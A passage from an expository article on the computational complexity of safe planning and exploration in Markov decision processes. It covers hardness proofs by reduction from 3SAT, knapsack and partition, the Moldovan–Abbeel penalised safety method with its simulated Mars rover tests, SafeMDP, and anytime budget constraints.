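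These values settle after three rounds because the agent can't stay in D, E and F for long. In other environments, the values may only approach the right answer. For an agent stuck on the endless road with its 1 in 10,000 risk per step, the chance of staying safe forever is zero, but after 10,000 rounds the calculated value is still 37%.

Linear programming avoids this problem. The planner looks for the smallest numbers p(s) that satisfy

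$$p(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s')$$

for every action in every state outside W that isn't unsafe, with p fixed at 0 in unsafe states and at 1 in W. The planner has to find W with the backward algorithm beforehand. Without that step, setting every p to zero would satisfy all the inequalities, even for states where the agent is perfectly safe.

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that linear programming constructs policies for many types of explicit MDPs in polynomial time. For a finite number of steps, the round-by-round method is also fast. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), each round takes |S|² × |A| operations for |S| states and |A| actions. Solving explicit MDPs is also *P-complete*, according to the same paper, which means it is among the hardest problems in P and that using many processors in parallel is unlikely to make it much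 faster.

### When the table doesn't fit

All these running times depend on the size of the table. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, which allow

$$2^{1024} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{308}$$

different configurations. A game may use only a tiny fraction of them, but even a table of that fraction could be far too large to store. The program that generates all these transitions, by contrast, fits on a cartridge that often holds only a few thousand bytes.

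With a compact model like this, even a one-step check can be hard. Suppose an action sets n switches at random, and harm occurs if the resulting values satisfy a given 3SAT formula. The action can cause harm exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether the action can cause harm is NP-hard. An explicit model would list all 2ⁿ outcomes of this one action, and the planner could read through them.

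Looking further ahead makes the problem even harder. In the 1990s, researchers in automated planning, where the task is usually to reach a goal, worked out how much harder. Their results use two classes of problems that both contain NP. *PSPACE* contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long that takes. *EXP*, also called EXPTIME, contains those solvable in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

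Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in a compact deterministic model is PSPACE-complete. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) restates this theorem alongside the results for random outcomes. Finding a plan can take a long time because the plan can be exponentially long. For example, thirty switches can form a binary counter that passes through about a billion values before it reaches the goal.

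Memory is less of a problem because the planner can use a divide-and-conquer method. To decide whether the agent can get from one state to another in 2ⁿ steps, the planner tries every possible halfway state. For each one, it checks the first half of the route, then reuses the same memory to check the second. It checks each half by splitting it in the same way. With n switches, the planner never needs to store more than about n states at a time, but it may take an enormous amount of time.

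Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that when actions have random outcomes, deciding whether a policy can reach the goal with at least a required probability is EXP-complete. If the policy may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A planner can then search the tree of actions and outcomes one branch at a time, which uses little memory but takes exponential time in the worst case.

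### From reaching a goal to avoiding harm

Adding a deadline turns these results into results about safety. A deterministic model with n switches has at most 2ⁿ states. If the agent can reach the goal, it can do so in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. To impose the deadline, we add n more switches that count the steps in binary. The agent can stay safely at the goal, but it enters an unsafe state if the counter runs out before it gets there.

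In the new model, the agent can stay safe forever exactly when a plan exists in the old one. The new description is only slightly longer, so deciding whether the agent can stay safe is PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. The new model resembles the corridor that leads to a pit, except that n switches describe a corridor with about 2ⁿ cells, so a page of rules can require a lookahead of a billion steps.

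The deadline argument also applies when outcomes are random. Rintanen proved that planning is EXP-hard even if the plan must succeed whatever happens and must never loop. If such a plan exists, there is also one that always finishes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Adding a deadline therefore makes it EXP-hard to guarantee absolute safety, even though the guarantee doesn't depend on the probabilities.

*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) cites a result directly about safety. The compact model is an electronic circuit whose memory cells, called latches, hold the current state. In each step, the environment sets some inputs and a controller sets the others, and the circuit must never signal an error. Deciding whether the controller can ensure this takes linear time given the full graph of states, but is EXP-complete given only the circuit.

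EXP-completeness is a stronger result than NP-hardness because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP. This follows because some problems in EXP are known not to be in P. Unlike in the vault example, the planner here can read all the rules, but it still can't always work out their consequences quickly.

A planner can expand the compact model into a full table and run the backward method on it, but this takes exponential time. In the worst case, other algorithms can at most reduce the exponent, and their running time still grows exponentially.

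Simpler rules don't necessarily make planning easy. Bylander showed that planning is NP-hard even when each action has only one condition and one effect. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes this case as NP-complete, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) treats its exact complexity as open, with no proof that it is in NP or that it is PSPACE-hard. Planning is PSPACE-complete if each action may have two conditions and one effect.

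A good policy may be too long to write down, because a table with one entry per state would be exponentially long. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore study plans of limited size in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. If the plan has to be a short, fixed sequence of actions, deciding whether a good enough one exists is NP^PP-complete. The class NP^PP is like NP, except that checking an answer can include a difficult calculation of probabilities. This makes the search easier than the hardest problems in EXP, but a fixed sequence can't react to what happens, so it may perform much worse than a policy that can.

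### Large sets in compressed form

These results describe what *Decision-Theoretic Planning* calls an "arbitrarily unfortunate" problem. Many real systems are more regular, which lets a planner handle whole sets of states at once. Brenguier and colleagues store a set as a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the switches. The set of all states in which switch 7 is on needs only one question, even if it contains trillions of states.

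Their program starts with the error states and works backwards, as in the seven-state example. For a bad set S, it finds the states from which the environment can force the circuit into S on the next step:

$$\mathrm{UPRE}(S) = \{\, q : \exists u\ \forall c,\ \delta(q,u,c) \in S \,\}.$$

Here u is the environment's input, c is the controller's response, and δ(q, u, c) is the next state. A state q qualifies if, for some u, every response c leads to a state in S. The program adds these states to the bad set and repeats the step until it finds no new ones.

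The program could handle circuits with several tens of latches and a few hundred logic gates. Forty latches allow about a trillion states, which is far too many for an explicit table but far fewer than Atari's 1,024 bits allow. The diagrams stay small only if the sets have a simple structure.

For some circuits, the basic method didn't finish, but a version that merges similar states did. Merging gives the environment extra moves, because it can make any move that is possible from at least one of the merged states. A controller that can win despite these extra moves can also win in the original circuit. If the controller can't win, the merging may be the cause, so the program has to split some of the merged states and try again.

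## Why is identifying safe policies NP-hard when the environment is uncertain?

Working backwards from harm requires a table of transitions, which an agent that is still exploring doesn't have. It can only guess how its environment works, and a policy that is safe under one guess may leave it stranded under another. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proves that deciding whether a policy is safe under this kind of uncertainty is NP-hard. The hardness doesn't come from the size of the environments, since those in the proof have only a few states for each clause of a logical formula.

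### A way home

In two examples from the paper, being safe means being able to get back. A novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely if the engine shuts down, and a careful skier doesn't go down into a valley that has no lift.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore start from a *home state* s₀ instead of a list of unsafe states. The agent must avoid getting stuck where it can't return home, as happens when a helicopter crashes. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can never get stuck. They require the environment to be *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake.

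The agent represents its uncertainty as a *belief* β, a probability distribution over possible environments. For example, the belief might assign probability 0.5 each to a gate on the way back being open or locked. The agent updates the belief as it observes more.

The agent explores with an *outbound policy* π_o until the *recall time* T, when someone ends the experiment, perhaps because fuel is low. It then switches to a *return policy* π_r. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if

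$$\exists \pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^P_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^P_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here P is the true environment, S_T is the agent's state at the recall time, and B is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The innermost expectation is the probability of getting home from S_T. The middle one averages this probability over the states the agent might be in when it is recalled, and the outer one averages over the possible environments. The number δ is the *safety level*.

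For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall has probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.999, the agent explores for about 1,000 steps on average. They let δ be less than 1 because most physical systems always have a tiny chance of breaking.

### Why simpler definitions fail

When some risk is allowed, a list of safe states and actions can't identify which policies are safe, because risk adds up over the course of a policy. Suppose the required safety level is 0.8 and each trip across a slope has a 10% chance of leaving the agent stranded. A policy that makes two trips leaves the agent able to get home with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which is enough. A policy that makes three trips uses the same states and actions, but its probability is 0.73, which is too low. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and one that is certain to end in a trap share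 their first action and a state along the way. A single table of safe actions was enough for absolute guarantees only because they allow no risk that could add up.

The definition of safety requires *one* return policy that works well enough across all the possible environments. Requiring only that each environment have some way home would be too weak, as the paper's counterexample shows. The agent can travel to a state B, from which two roads lead back. In one environment only the upper road reaches home, and in the other only the lower one does. The two environments are equally likely, and the agent can't tell at B which one it is in. Each environment has a way home, but any return policy has to pick a road and fails half the time.

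Checking safety in a single model that averages the possible environments can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each attempt to pass succeeds with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. In reality, a locked gate stays locked, so the agent gets home with probability 0.5 however often it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel give a three-state example in which a policy is likewise safe in the averaged model but unsafe under the belief.

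### Turning a formula into an environment

The hardness proof translates any 3SAT formula into an environment, a belief and a policy. The environment has a home state D, another state S and one stage for each clause. Each stage contains three states, one for each *literal* (a variable or its negation) in the clause.

The agent can go from D to S, and from S to any state in the first stage. From each state in a stage, it can try to move to any state in the next one, and from the last stage it can try to move to D. It can also stay where it is, but it can't go back to an earlier stage. Moves out of D and S always work, but a move out of a literal's state works only if that literal is true, so if the agent enters a state whose literal is false, it can never leave.

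Under the agent's belief, each variable is independently true or false with probability 1/2, and its value is fixed before the agent starts. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ equally likely worlds, one for each assignment of true or false to the variables.

The policy to check is to go from D to S and wait there. If the recall comes at any time after the first step, the agent will be at S, so the policy's safety depends on whether the agent can get from S back to D.

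*If the formula has a solution*, one of the worlds matches it. In that world every clause contains a true literal, and a return policy that passes through those literals gets the agent home. That world has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the belief, so this policy gets the agent home with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ.

*If the formula has no solution*, then in every world all three literals of some clause are false. Every route home passes through that clause's stage, so the agent gets stuck there or earlier, and its chance of getting home is zero.

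The policy is therefore δ-safe for some positive δ exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with m clauses needs 3m + 2 states, which take polynomial time to construct. A polynomial-time test for positive safety would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, so testing for it is NP-hard.

Take three variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃), (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃).

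There are eight worlds, each with probability 1/8. One possible return policy goes through "x₂" in the first stage, "not x₁" in the second and "x₂" in the third.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Does any route lead home? | What happens to this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | stuck at stage 2 |
| true | true | false | no, stage 2 is closed | stuck at stage 2 |
| true | false | true | no, stage 3 is closed | stuck at stage 1 |
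| true | false | false | yes | stuck at stage 1 |
| false | true | true | yes | gets home |
| false | true | false | yes | gets home |
| false | false | true | yes | stuck at stage 1 |
| false | false | false | no, stage 1 is closed | stuck at stage 1 |

A route exists in five of the eight worlds, but this policy gets home in only two, with probability 0.25. No other return policy does better. A route works only if all the literals it passes through are true, so a route that relies on k variables, and never needs the same variable to be both true and false, succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. No single variable can satisfy all three clauses of this formula, so k is at least 2. Learning along the way doesn't help, because the agent finds out that a literal is false only by getting stuck on it.

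Each of these clauses blocks the way home in exactly one world. Three variables allow eight such clauses, one for each combination of negations. If the formula contains seven of them, only one world has a route, and the agent gets home with probability 1/8. If it contains all eight, the formula has no solution and the agent can't get home in any world.

### What exactly is hard

The policy in the proof is trivial because it only takes one step and waits, but it is hard to determine whether the agent has any chance of getting back.

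The proof shows that it is hard to check whether a *given* policy is safe. This differs slightly from the theorem, in which the NP-hard problem is to decide "whether there exist δ-safe policies". The answer to that question is always yes, because the agent is allowed to stay at D forever, and that policy is safe at every level. The theorem's wording would be correct if the agent could not wait at D. Every policy would then have to go to S, and if the recall came after that, a policy with a positive safety level would exist only if the formula had a solution.

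The proof also depends on how the belief is written. A list of all the worlds would have 2ⁿ entries, and a planner could quickly check each one for a route. The proof instead describes the belief by stating only that n coins are fair and which moves each coin controls. As with compact models, a short description represents an exponentially large set, but here it is the set of possible environments rather than the set of states.

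A bigger limitation is that, in the proof, a policy is safe if it has any chance above zero of getting home. If a formula has 30 variables and one solution, that chance can be as low as one in a billion, and a designer would reject such a policy just as they would reject one with no chance.

These environments are easy at the safety levels designers care about. A route that relies on k variables works with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so no formula gives a route with a higher chance than 0.5, and the planner can answer "no" for any level above that without looking at the clauses. For a lower level such as 0.25, it only needs to try every choice of one or two variables. For any fixed level δ, the number of choices grows polynomially.

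A small change to the belief makes the problem hard at any fixed level between 0 and 1. Suppose that with probability q every move works, and otherwise the coins decide as before. If the formula has no solution, the agent gets home with probability exactly q. If it has one, the probability is at least q + (1 − q)2⁻ⁿ. To make the problem hard at a level of 0.9, we choose q so that the second number equals 0.9:

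$$q = \frac{0.9 - 2^{-n}}{1 - 2^{-n}}.$$

The policy is then 0.9-safe exactly when the formula has a solution. With 30 variables, q differs from 0.9 by only about one part in ten billion, so this shows that an exact test is hard at high safety levels, but not that it is hard to tell a safe policy from a clearly dangerous one.

### Hard even with a list of worlds

Later work gives stronger results without needing exponentially many worlds. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) considers an explicit list of environments that share states and actions but have different transitions. The agent needs one policy that reaches its target with probability 1 in all of them, which corresponds to a safety level of 1.

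Their proof also uses formulas, but each *clause* becomes a world, and the agent chooses the values of the variables. In a simplified version, the agent visits the variables in turn and sets each to true or false. In a clause's world, it goes straight to the target as soon as it picks a value that makes the clause true. If it sets every variable without making the clause true, it ends in a trap.

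The formula from the table then gives only three worlds. An agent that sets x₁ to false reaches the target immediately in the second and third worlds. In the first world it moves on to x₂, sets it to true and reaches the target there. The agent can't adapt its choices to the clause because all the remaining worlds look the same while it is travelling. A single policy therefore works in every world exactly when the formula has a solution.

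If the target is home and all m worlds are equally likely, every return policy has at most a 1 − 1/m chance of getting home when the formula is unsolvable. With 100 clauses, the planner has to tell a certain return from one with a 99% chance, a much larger difference than one part in ten billion. In the 1990s, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to tell solvable 3SAT formulas from those in which no choice of values satisfies noticeably more than seven-eighths of the clauses. Applied to these worlds, his theorem makes it NP-hard to tell a return that always works from one that fails almost one time in eight, which is a large enough difference for designers to care about.

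For policies that look only at the current state, van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because a computer can check a proposed policy in each world separately. Policies with memory can succeed in more environments. For example, if chance sets x and the agent must then set y to the opposite value, the agent has to remember x. With memory allowed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the policy can be very large. The researchers construct environments with 2n worlds, and a number of states proportional to n, in which every successful policy has to distinguish at least 2ⁿ histories.

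The number of possible worlds makes this hard. A planner can track the agent's state and the set of worlds that are still possible, ruling out a world whenever the agent sees a transition that can't happen there. For absolute safety, it can then run the backward algorithm on these combinations of state and set. But the number of non-empty sets grows from seven with three worlds to about a billion with thirty.

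Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) show in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of worlds, and that it is PSPACE-complete for safety as well when the number can grow. They also study a slightly weaker requirement, that the probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1 but need not reach it.

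A pack of cards illustrates the difference between succeeding with probability 1 and succeeding with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If one card is missing, a player can keep drawing and reshuffling until every other card has turned up, then name the missing one. The player succeeds with probability 1. If one card is duplicated instead, the player can only guess that it is the card that turns up most often. More draws make the guess more reliable, but it can always be wrong. In a single known MDP, if policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1. When the environment is uncertain, finding policies that get arbitrarily close to 1 is just as hard as finding one that reaches 1, and it also takes polynomial time if the number of worlds is fixed.

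When the required probability is below 1, the problem is hard even with only two possible worlds. Chatterjee and colleagues cite Raskin and Sankur's proof that it is NP-hard to decide, within a given tolerance, whether one policy can reach that probability in both worlds. The best policy may also have to choose actions at random.

### Linked and independent unknowns

In Moldovan and Abbeel's proof, a single coin flip determines whether several states are open. If the flip makes x₂ true, every state labelled "x₂" is open and every state labelled "not x₂" is closed. If each state had its own coin flip instead, every route through m stages would work with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so there would be no better route to search for.

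Research on *robust* MDPs, where the planner prepares for the worst environment in a given set, finds a similar divide. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) that a planner can find near-optimal policies in polynomial time if the worst case for each state and action is independent of all the others. Brorholt and colleagues made a similar simplification when they built their shield using the worst values within separately estimated ranges.

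Kitamura and colleagues prove that, without independence, finding even a *nearly* optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set is a finite list of transition models. They also disprove earlier claims that a standard method of gradual improvement always finds such a policy. In their counterexample, which has three states and two possible models, the method can start from a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 and stay near it, although another policy has a cost of only 0.1.

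*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also proves hardness with just two models. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each policy in the constructed environment divides the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case value equals half the total only if the two sums are equal. The best achievable worst-case value therefore shows whether an equal split exists, so it is NP-hard to find the best policy among those that don't choose actions at random.

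*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) studies policies that offer a menu of actions in each state, and calls a policy safe if it meets a standard of near-optimality under every possible model. Deciding whether a policy fails this standard under some model is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty is independent and each menu has only one action. The proof uses differences between action values, and both values in a difference must come from the same model, which links the unknowns again.

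The dependencies between places that make the problem hard in the worst case also let an agent explore safely. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the agent has to learn about places before it visits them, which is possible only if what it sees in one place gives it information about another. For example, a rover that sees a cliff from a distance learns at once about all the moves that would cross it. A planner could assume independence, but the agent would then be unable to learn this way.

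### One cautious model instead of many

Since the exact condition is too hard to check, Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that can be checked in polynomial time. They average the possible environments but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain.

Let p be the average of the uncertain transition probabilities P under the belief. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

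$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

It is zero if the agent knows what the action does, and negative otherwise. Their second theorem applies when the expected total reward of every policy lies between 0 and 1 in every possible environment. This holds if the only reward is 1 for getting home, because the total is then a probability. The theorem says that for any policy, the averaged model with the penalties never gives a higher value than the true average over the environments:

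$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s,\pi}\Big[\sum_t R\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{p}_{s,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[R] + \sigma\big)\Big].$$

So if a policy looks safe enough in the penalised model, it really is.

The proof begins with a correction that would make the two sides equal:

$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(P - p)\,V(s')\big],$$

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ in the same environment. With this correction, let Δ(s) be the difference between the two sides from state s. Subtracting their value equations gives

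$$\Delta(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Delta(s').$$

This is the equation for the value of a policy that never receives any reward, so Δ is zero everywhere.

Computing the exact correction would require the policy's value V in every possible environment. Because V lies between 0 and 1, each term (P − p)V is at least 0 where P is larger than p and at least P − p where P is smaller. Replacing each term with min(0, P − p) therefore cannot raise the total. The theorem in the conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper has "max" instead of "min", which would turn the penalty into a bonus, but the paper's algorithm has the correct sign.

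The gate shows how much caution this adds. Suppose the gate is open with probability g. An attempt to pass has two possible results, getting through and staying put, and each contributes −g(1 − g) to the penalty. The value v of standing at the gate satisfies

$$v = g + (1-g)\,v - 2g(1-g),$$

which gives v = 2g − 1. If the gate is open with probability 0.8, the plain average suggests that the agent is certain to get home, and the penalised model gives 0.6. The estimated risk is 0.4, exactly twice the true risk.

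Moldovan and Abbeel observed the same factor in a small grid of squares with different heights. The agent can go down any drop but climb only one level at a time. One move was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. Their method made the move only when the required safety level was 0.6 or lower.

With the penalties, the planner can solve two ordinary problems one after the other. It first finds the return policy with the highest value in the penalised model, where reaching home earns a reward of 1. The policy's value v(s) at each state s is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s.

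The planner then looks for the outbound policy that explores best, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t} \big((1-\gamma)\,v(S_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

The superscript γp means that the run continues with probability γ at each step. The factor 1 − γ is the probability of a recall at that step, so v is weighted by the probability that the agent is in each state when the recall happens. The other term is the penalty for uncertainty before the recall.

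Linear programming solves both problems efficiently because an average model replaces the linked worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel noted in an earlier workshop paper with the same title that this kind of planning is tractable when the transition probabilities are known.

In the environments from the hardness proof, every literal is true with probability 0.5. The lower bound at S is then zero whether or not the formula has a solution, since 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 even for the last stage. The method is fast because it rejects the policy in both cases and so never has to determine which one holds.

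### A rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres wide. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The rover started with a rough height map from a satellite and could measure nearby heights more accurately than distant ones.

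The researchers ran each simulation for 15,000 steps and measured how far the *entropy* of the height map fell. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a larger reduction means the rover learned more.

| Exploration method | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
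| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even at a safety level of 0.98, the safe rover learned more than twice as much. Lowering the level from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the amount it learned nearly fivefold. At level 1, the rover couldn't explore at all.

Checking safety in the plain averaged model, without penalties, took 2.55 seconds per step. At a level of 0.98, this did as badly as having no safety requirement, so the average is misleading in practice as well as in theory.

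In randomly generated grids with up to 1,600 squares, the safe agent also uncovered more of the map than agents without a safety requirement, which often got trapped before they had seen much. This advantage depends on the terrain and would disappear in an ergodic environment, where the agent could never get trapped.

Planning took about three to seven times as long with the safety constraint as without it, and the rover had to replan after every step. Eleven seconds of planning is acceptable for a rover that needs many minutes to cross one square, but it would be too long for a helicopter.

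The safety level applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition. After every step, the algorithm updates its belief and treats the agent's current state as the new home. At level 0.98, each new plan can carry another 2% risk of being unable to return, so these risks can add up, as they can with the satellite shields.

### Known moves, unknown ground

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, considered this linear programming too demanding even for small environments. Their SafeMDP algorithm keeps the idea of a way home but assumes much more about the world. Moves are deterministic, and the agent knows where each one leads. The only unknown is each state's safety value, which must stay above a threshold h.

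Safety values also have to change smoothly from place to place. If they can change by at most L per metre, a measurement in one state says something about its neighbours. The agent can classify a new state s as safe if a state s′ that it already trusts satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

where l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at s′ and d is the distance between the states. For example, if the cautious estimate is 5 above the threshold and values change by at most 2 per metre, every state within 2.5 metres is safe.

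The agent may visit a safe state only if it can reach that state from the states it trusts and return to them, passing only through safe states. Because the agent knows where every move leads, a simple graph search can check this. The algorithm treats every doubtful state as forbidden, so the planner needs only one pessimistic map of the environment instead of a single policy that works across many possible environments.

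Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The agent has to start from a set of states known to be safe, because otherwise even its first move could be unsafe.

SafeMDP was also tested on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. A version that ignored the need to return quickly got stuck. Another version, which considered the way back but not the steepness of slopes, crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The experiment used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, so the proof doesn't cover these results.

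SafeMDP estimates safety values with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces it with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The agent keeps running totals for each state, so the time to process a new measurement doesn't grow as data accumulates. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain, this method found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, in much less time and without any safety violations.

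It still needs known moves, a safe starting set and safety values that vary smoothly. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for hillsides but fails where safety changes abruptly, such as at a locked gate. It can also fail in the environments built from formulas, where states labelled "x₂" and "not x₂" can be adjacent, and in every world one is open and the other is a trap.

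## Which safety requirements are hard even in a known environment?

An agent with a complete table of its environment can quickly work out how to avoid unsafe states. But many safety requirements limit a running total. A car must not use more fuel than its tank holds, and a patient must not receive more than a certain dose of radiation. Planning under such limits can be NP-hard even in a fully known environment with a single state.

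### A budget that holds at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that the agent must never exceed, not even briefly. Each action has a cost, and over a run of H steps the costs c₁, c₂ and so on have to satisfy an *anytime constraint*:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\Big] = 1.$$

In a driving example, the cost of a road is the fuel needed to drive it, the budget B is the tank's capacity, and a filling station has a negative cost. Avoiding unsafe states is a special case in which entering an unsafe state costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the budget is 0.

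A policy that looks only at the current state can do very badly under such a budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has two steps. The first step has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second, the agent can take an action with a cost of 10 and a reward of 100, or do nothing. If the agent remembers the first cost, it can act only when that cost was 0, and earn 50 on average. Without that memory it can never safely act, because the total cost might reach 20, so it earns nothing.

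The planner can solve this by making the accumulated cost part of the state, like a fuel gauge. McMahan and Zhu's method lists every pair of a state and an accumulated cost that the agent can reach without risking an immediate breach of the budget. Any standard planning method can then solve the problem on these pairs. With S states, A actions and up to n possible costs per action, the running time is at most proportional to

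$$H S^2 A\, n\, D,$$

where D is the largest number of different totals the agent could face at any one step. D can be enormous. If the agent can choose whether to pay costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, D doubles with every step and passes a billion after 30.

### Packing a knapsack

Unless P = NP, no method is fast on all such problems. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the *knapsack problem*, a standard NP-hard problem. Given items that each have a value and a weight, the task is to decide whether some selection reaches a required total value without exceeding a weight limit.

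The knapsack problem translates into an environment with one state and two actions. At step i, the agent either takes item i, which adds the item's value to the reward and counts its weight against the budget, or leaves it. A policy that stays within the budget and earns the required reward exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. The planning problem is therefore NP-complete, even though nothing in this environment is random.

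Choosing actions at random doesn't help. If a randomised policy keeps to the budget, the agent can instead always take the best of the actions that policy might choose. It then reaches only situations the randomised policy could have reached, so it still keeps to the budget and earns at least as much reward.

In this environment, safety itself is easy, since the agent can leave every item. The hard part is to combine safety with a high reward. The same holds for any single budget with an explicit model. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) shows that a planner can minimise the worst-case cost by working backwards. For an anytime constraint with fixed costs, the calculation is

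$$m_h(s) = \min_a \Big[\,c_h(s,a) + \max\big(0,\ \max_{s'} m_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here m_h(s) is the smallest remaining budget that is enough from state s at step h, s′ ranges over the possible next states, and m is zero after the last step. An action is safe exactly when the remaining budget covers the amount in the square brackets. A driver follows the same rule by always keeping enough fuel to reach the next filling station. Computing m takes time proportional to HS²A, so a shield for one budget is quick to compute, but finding the best policy that shield allows is NP-hard.

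### Two budgets

With two or more budgets, finding *any* policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard. A small example shows the connection to lookahead. Charges of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 arrive in that order, and the agent must put each on account A or account B. Neither account may exceed 6.

| Charge | Balances if both 3s go on A | Balances if the 3s are split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
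| 3 | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 6 and 2 | 5 and 3 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 7 and 5, over the limit |

Splitting the 3s breaks no limit at the time and looks prudent because it leaves room on both accounts. But each account can then take only one of the three remaining charges of 2, so the balances of 3 and 3 are irrecoverable. The agent breaks a limit on the fourth charge if it puts the first two 2s on the same account, and on the fifth otherwise. When the second charge arrives, a three-step check still allows the split, but a four-step check rejects it.

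McMahan and Zhu's proof uses the same arrangement for any list of whole numbers. The environment has one state and two actions, step h brings a charge of x_h, and each limit is half the total. A policy can therefore keep to both limits only by splitting the charges between the two accounts so that their sums are equal. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. The five charges above are an easy instance because a planner can check all 32 ways of assigning them and find the two that work, but the theorem covers lists of any length and numbers of any size.

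The backward calculation for a single budget fails here because there is no longer one smallest sufficient amount. The three charges of 2 fit if the two budgets have room for 6 and 0, 4 and 2, 2 and 4, or 0 and 6. The planner has to keep track of all these combinations, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of charges.

Settling for less than the best possible reward doesn't make the problem easier, because an algorithm would still have to find a policy that stays within the limits, and finding one is already NP-hard.

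### Round numbers and small overdrafts

Budgets are hard to plan for only when the numbers are large or very precise. With 100 charges of at most 1,000 each, each limit is at most 50,000, and the balance on one account determines the balance on the other. A planner then needs to consider at most about 5 million combinations of step and balance, although there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign the charges. If the charges have 30 digits each, the list of balances can become as unmanageable as the list of assignments, because a few digits, like the rules of a compact model, can describe a huge number of situations.

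McMahan and Zhu prove that with d budgets and costs of k binary digits, the number of different totals satisfies

$$D \le H^d\, 2^{(k+1)d}.$$

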